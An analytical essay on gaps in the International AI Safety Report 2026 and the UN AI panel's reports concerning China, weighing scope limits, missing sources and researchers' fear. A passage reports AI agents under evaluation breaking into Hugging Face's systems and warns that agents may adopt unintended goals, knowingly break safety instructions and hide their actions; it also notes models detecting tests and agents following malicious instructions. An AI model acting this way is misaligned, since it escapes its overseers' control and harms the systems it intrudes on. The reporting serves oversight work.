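Two international bodies regularly assess AI risks for governments. One leaves most human rights questions to the other, which is not allowed to discuss military AI. Much of what their reports omit is therefore outside their scope. Fear of speaking publicly is a better explanation for some gaps within their scope, where the assessors depend on what people in each country have been willing and able to publish.

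### How the International AI Safety Report is made

World leaders called for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the resulting report, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a BISI briefing of the same title.

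A team of more than 30 independent writers drafts the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and then companies, civil society groups, senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel review a combined draft. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the panel's members, who give only technical feedback. The writers use the feedback where they think it appropriate. A Chinese nominee can therefore object to a sentence but, unlike a signatory of a consensus statement, can't veto it.

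Nominees may still influence the text indirectly. According to a British government notice about the *International AI Safety Report*, panel members will promote the findings in their own countries. Promoting them would be awkward for China's nominee if they included a chapter on Chinese police. The writers might leave out such a chapter to spare the nominee or to keep China involved, though there is no public evidence that they have done so. The published list of nominating countries includes China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, Russia or Iran, so the report can evidently be published even when a major power has no nominee.

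The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research instead of collecting new evidence. For the first edition, published in January 2025, its writers accepted papers that had not been peer reviewed, but looked for signs of quality such as clear methods, an honest discussion of limitations and influence among scientists. These criteria are sensible, but they would exclude an engineer's memory of an accident, or a test result that a university had told its author not to publish. A good paper in Chinese that few foreigners have cited would also be at a disadvantage.

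The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable models. Its chapters on risk cover crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. No section is about surveillance, political repression or military use, though Bengio and colleagues report that groups associated with states use AI in cyberattacks. The previous edition also covered privacy, bias, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics after a consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN panel.

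A chapter on privacy would have been a natural place to cover surveillance. But copyright and the environment were also removed, and Beijing gains nothing in particular from that, so the change looks like an ordinary division of labour.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that models improve faster than researchers can study them, that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that nobody has systematic data on how often criminals use AI. These weaknesses in the evidence affect research everywhere, but the personal risks researchers face distort the evidence by removing more of it from some countries than from others.

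### The UN panel and the Singapore Consensus

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and approved the 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Members promise not to take instructions from any government. Their nationality is a poor guide to their personal risk. The panel lists Hoda Heidari under Iran, for example, but she teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

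In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report after about three months of work. The report represents a broad consensus, and members don't have to endorse every point, so a single frightened member has less power over the text than at a Track II dialogue. However, the resolution that created the panel limits it to "the non-military domain". Governments discuss autonomous weapons in a separate UN forum, but that is a negotiation rather than an assessment, and neither of the two assessments covers military uses of AI.

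The panel warns that AI has expanded the capacity for "population-scale monitoring and societal control", and that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", but it names no government as an example. Its evidence on police and courts comes largely from Britain and the United States, and includes an American Civil Liberties Union count of at least 14 wrongful arrests after police relied on facial recognition. A reader who followed the references might conclude that AI surveillance is mainly a problem in democracies.

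The panel's vagueness protects more than authoritarian governments. The panel describes robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice as using clones of "a sitting Head of State", and readers have to check the reference to learn which one. It also reports that a health assistant in "a national digital health application" diagnosed patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a foreign rival. The vague wording hides a reason to be sceptical of this favourable claim, because the reference is a trade magazine's article about a product from the Russian state-controlled bank Sber.

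Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it, and that this attempt at neutrality is itself political. If he is right, the vagueness benefits American developers as much as Chinese police.

A UN body has reasons to be tactful even if none of its members is afraid. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A panel that named the worst offenders might alienate the governments it wants to advise.

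Chinese state media have reported the panel's most alarming message. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and lists human rights among the panel's seven subjects. But the download page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the full text in English and French and only the executive summary in Chinese, and the summary doesn't mention surveillance. The most likely reason is the cost or speed of translation, since readers of Arabic, Russian and Spanish also get only the summary.

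The panel lists seven gaps in its evidence, including the effect of AI on productivity and the risk that terrorists will use AI to make pathogens, but it does not list restrictions on what researchers may publish. Elsewhere it acknowledges that most evidence comes from rich, English-speaking places and that developers decide what outsiders learn about their models. It also warns that deepfakes of female journalists may discourage women from taking part in public life, but it does not consider whether fear has also silenced some of the researchers whose work it relies on.

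The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, has the narrower purpose of setting an agenda for technical research on how to assess risks, build trustworthy systems and keep control of them after release. More than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed. Two of the eight scientists on its planning committee, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua. The agenda isn't meant to evaluate any government's conduct, so the absence of repression from it isn't evidence that contributors were afraid to raise the subject. Researchers in China can cite it to support applications for money to study loss of control.

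### Counting Chinese contributors and sources

It is hard to count how many sources in an assessment come from China, because reference lists give authors' names but usually not their employers. Someone with a Chinese surname may work in Toronto, and someone with a German one may work in Beijing. The lists of contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are more useful, because they give affiliations:

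| Role | Total | From mainland Chinese organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, not counting the chair | 33 | 1 (Concordia AI) |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 2 (Tsinghua University) |
| Companies that reviewed the draft | 18 | 0 |

The listed companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42, from the United Arab Emirates, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. The list doesn't show whether Chinese companies declined, needed permission or were never invited. In any case, they missed a chance to correct mistakes about their models.

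Of the UN report's 386 references, four list a Chinese organisation as author, with two by Alibaba's Qwen team and two by DeepSeek. This is a minimum count of Chinese work, because it leaves out references that list people as authors, such as a comparison of countries' AI governance by Zeng Yi and colleagues.

By the same method, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have seven references in total. Six of these concern safety policies, dangerous capabilities or misuse, while the four Chinese references present new models.

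Chinese researchers have published plenty on those subjects too. Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports and Fudan University's papers on self-replication are in English and free to read, yet the UN panel cites none of them. The panel had little time and may have doubted some of the findings. Fear of speaking publicly in China can't explain the omission, because the researchers had already published this work.

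### Five possible gaps

The table gives a judgement on each of five subjects about which the assessments contain little or nothing from China or similar states. "Missing sources" means the assessors had little published evidence to use.

| Subject | Main reason for the gap | Strength of the case for fear |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Chinese AI companies | Missing sources | Weak for ordinary accidents, moderate where officials are involved |
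| Harm from state systems | Excluded scope for armies, missing sources for police and courts | Strong, but lack of access might be enough to explain the gap |
| Political censorship as a harm | Excluded scope in one assessment, and Chinese rules that count censorship as safety | Strong for researchers in China |
| Dissent inside companies | Missing sources | Plausible, with little evidence either way |
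| Other authoritarian states | Few advanced models and few sources | Weak for frontier AI safety, stronger for state systems |

The UN panel can do a lot with a well-documented incident. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel analysed the breach that September in its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). According to the brief, the agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that let them. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it worries that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

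If the same thing had happened at a Chinese company that told only a ministry, the panel would have had nothing to analyse. Suppose American and Chinese companies each have 20 serious incidents a year, and outsiders hear about ten of the American ones but only one of the Chinese ones. An assessor who counts public reports would think American companies were ten times as accident-prone. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with cyberattacks, because much of the evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses of how attackers used their products.

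Commercial secrecy is enough to explain silence about most accidents at Chinese companies. Fear becomes a more plausible explanation if an accident involves a police force or a ministry.

The argument that fear explains this gap is strongest for state systems, as Lao Dongyan's suspension from Weibo suggests. But researchers in China would need more than protection from punishment to fill it. The American Civil Liberties Union could count wrongful arrests because defendants, lawyers and journalists had made them public, and researchers in China would need comparable records.

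Censorship is missing from Chinese safety research for a different reason. Official tests reward a model for refusing political questions. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, mentions two academic tests, ChineseSafe and ChiSafetyBench, that check whether a model can recognise text classed as unsafe under Chinese rules. An assessor who copied scores from such tests into an international comparison could mistake obedience to censors for protection against weapons. OpenAI's GPT-4o also did well, so a high score doesn't prove deliberate political training.

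The UN panel cites a study of 37 countries, which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The panel attributes this to training data. It doesn't discuss rules that require developers to make their models refuse some requests.

Political training may also cause technical problems. Remler cites the American security company CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive. If 20% of its programs normally had such flaws, up to 30% would after a sensitive request. A Chinese researcher could report the flaws without much trouble, but explaining what triggers them would be riskier.

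The UN report doesn't cover disputes inside companies in any country, and the panel doesn't discuss whistleblowers, so it is hard to blame Chinese conditions for the gap. The missing information could still matter a great deal. If half of a company's safety team opposed releasing a model, that would be useful to know even if every published test looked fine.

Other authoritarian states contribute people to both assessments but few findings about the dangers of AI. In the UN report, the references from the Russian companies SberDevices and Yandex and from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute all concern their own language models. These countries have fewer leading models than China, so there is less to find. The Russian treason trials may have deterred some papers, but nobody knows how many.

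### What foreign testers can see

Foreigners can fill some of these gaps by testing open-weight models, without any Chinese researcher taking a risk. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, which has run its own tests of DeepSeek's models.

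In the tests Remler describes, CAISI ran the models on its own computers, so filters on a Chinese website could not affect the answers. It asked 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, and measured how many of the Party's talking points appeared in the answers. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1 scored 9.3% and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25%, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next about 14%, and American models between 1.4% and 3.6%.

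Remler concludes that Chinese models move closer to the Party's ideology with each generation. The figures show this for two versions of one DeepSeek model but not for the industry, since the Alibaba model came out later than both and scored lower than the second version.

CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American models. Shanghai AI Laboratory had publicly reported a similar weakness in other Chinese models, so researchers in China could say most of what they knew about this problem openly.

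Foreign testers also leave gaps. Remler points out that the most rigorous studies of whether AI could help make biological weapons have consistently omitted Chinese models. One study from February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of what Americans know about Chinese models comes from China. Remler's report on threats to US national security includes charts of hacking ability that draw partly on tests by Concordia AI in Beijing.

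A tester in London can download a Chinese company's model and test what it can do, but can't see how people have used it. The tester also can't see whether the company uses a stronger, unreleased model internally, whether an agent has escaped its test environment, how often a police force acts on the model's mistakes, or what filters the company adds on its own servers.

Remler relies on procurement records and leaks for evidence of state use. One leaked dataset, from a server linked to Baidu, contained instructions for a model to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". Leaked documents from a Beijing company, GoLaxy, described a system powered by DeepSeek that built psychological profiles and ran influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Leaks can reveal things that no laboratory test would, but they are poor evidence of how common a practice is,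 and outsiders can't repeat them as they can a test.

### Whose interests the testers serve

Remler is a former State Department adviser who writes openly from the standpoint of American security. He wants the US government to test Chinese models in secret as well as in public, and to share the results with allies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of advanced chips to China. Britain's AI Security Institute has national loyalties too, and supplies nine of the 14 named secretariat staff for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

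None of this makes a measurement wrong, and Chinese scientists can rerun the tests on the same model weights. National interests are more likely to affect what testers choose to measure and how others describe the results. CAISI's 190 questions can show that a model repeats Beijing's positions, but they don't test whether American models favour Washington's. The UN panel cites research suggesting that language models generally reflect their creators' ideology.

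Remler's conclusions also go beyond his evidence in places. He writes that Chinese developers "have done nothing" about biological risks, though he also reports that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biological questions. He found that refusal rates fell sharply between releases of other models, from 98% to 6% for Tencent's Hunyuan and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's Doubao. Those drops are alarming, but his findings better support a complaint that safeguards are inconsistent than a claim that there are none.

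If evaluators in countries with less at stake in the rivalry, such as Brazil or Singapore, got the same results as CAISI, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss those results as American propaganda.

### Confidential and anonymous submissions

Assessors could invite researchers to send evidence privately, but for someone in China this might be more dangerous than publishing it. Chinese law punishes people who give secrets or "intelligence" to foreign organisations, and the secretariat that would receive submissions to the *International AI Safety Report* is largely part of the British government. A prosecutor could describe a private message to the secretariat as spying much more easily than a public paper.

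Publishing anonymously may not help either. If only six people saw a test result, an anonymous account of it puts all six under suspicion, including the five who didn't write it. Readers abroad also can't judge the methods of someone they know nothing about.

It would be safer to treat a private suggestion only as a reason to run a test. If someone who has seen a paper on Chinese social media recommends trying a type of prompt, testers abroad can try it on a downloaded model and publish their own result without citing that person. Readers can then check the result. This wouldn't work for police systems or accidents. Assessors should also avoid asking for unpublished details of software flaws, which Chinese rules may forbid researchers to send abroad.

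### Statements about what contributors could not say

Contributors could instead declare which subjects they had to avoid. But a Chinese scientist who wrote "I could not discuss police use of AI" would be criticising the government. Publishing only totals for each country would do little to hide who made the declaration when the writing team has only one member from a Chinese organisation.

A technique called randomised response protects contributors better. Each contributor secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes", and those who get tails say truthfully whether they left something out for fear of a penalty. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person left anything out. If 20 of the 33 writers said yes, about 16.5 of those answers would come from people who got heads. The other 3.5 would come from the 16.5 people who got tails, which suggests that about 21% of the writers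 had left something out.

With so few people, the margin of error would be about 33 percentage points, so the true share could be anything up to about half. Even with 100 contributors, the margin would be about 19 points. Because nearly all the contributors work outside China, the result would mostly describe the fears of people working in other countries.

The assessors could avoid the problem by writing the statement themselves from public information, so that no contributor would have to reveal anything. They might say that they found no independent error rates for court software in China, and that Chinese law restricts the release of official data. The main drawback is that a government that disliked the statement could withdraw its nominee. Members of the UN panel who live in the countries concerned might also face questions at home about why they allowed it, even though they don't have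 to endorse every point.

### Authors in exile

Researchers who have left China could write or review the passages that their former colleagues can't. They know the language and the institutions, and some have worked on the systems those passages describe. But their knowledge goes out of date, and they may judge the government more harshly than those who stayed. Assessors could partly correct for both problems by asking emigrants for documents that others can check.

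Exile doesn't remove the risk to a researcher's relatives in China, and it can endanger former colleagues, whom officials may suspect of supplying any recent detail. Assessors would need to let exiled authors stay anonymous and omit details that only a few insiders could know, which would make the passages less convincing. Beijing might also refuse to nominate anyone to a panel that employed prominent exiles. The assessment would then gain frank criticism of the government but lose scientists whose warnings about losing control of AI can reach Chinese officials.

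### Separate national chapters

Each country's experts could write a chapter on their own country. A Chinese chapter would include research that foreigners overlook, and readers could compare the subjects it covers with those in the British or Brazilian chapter. But a few named people would be responsible for everything in it, and officials would probably want to read it before publication. Its omission of police or censorship would look like the considered opinion of Chinese scientists.

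The UN's human rights reviews address part of this problem by using separate documents. For each country, the Human Rights Council considers a report by the government, a second compiled from UN documents, and a summary of submissions from activists and other groups. An AI assessment could print a national chapter next to one by outside experts, so that no Chinese author would have to sign the criticism.

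But even this format has not protected everyone who tried to take part. The activist Cao Shunli campaigned for ordinary citizens to have a say in China's report for its 2013 review. That September, the authorities detained her at Beijing's airport as she was leaving for human rights training in Geneva. She fell seriously ill in custody and died in March 2014. Her supporters say she was denied proper medical care in custody.
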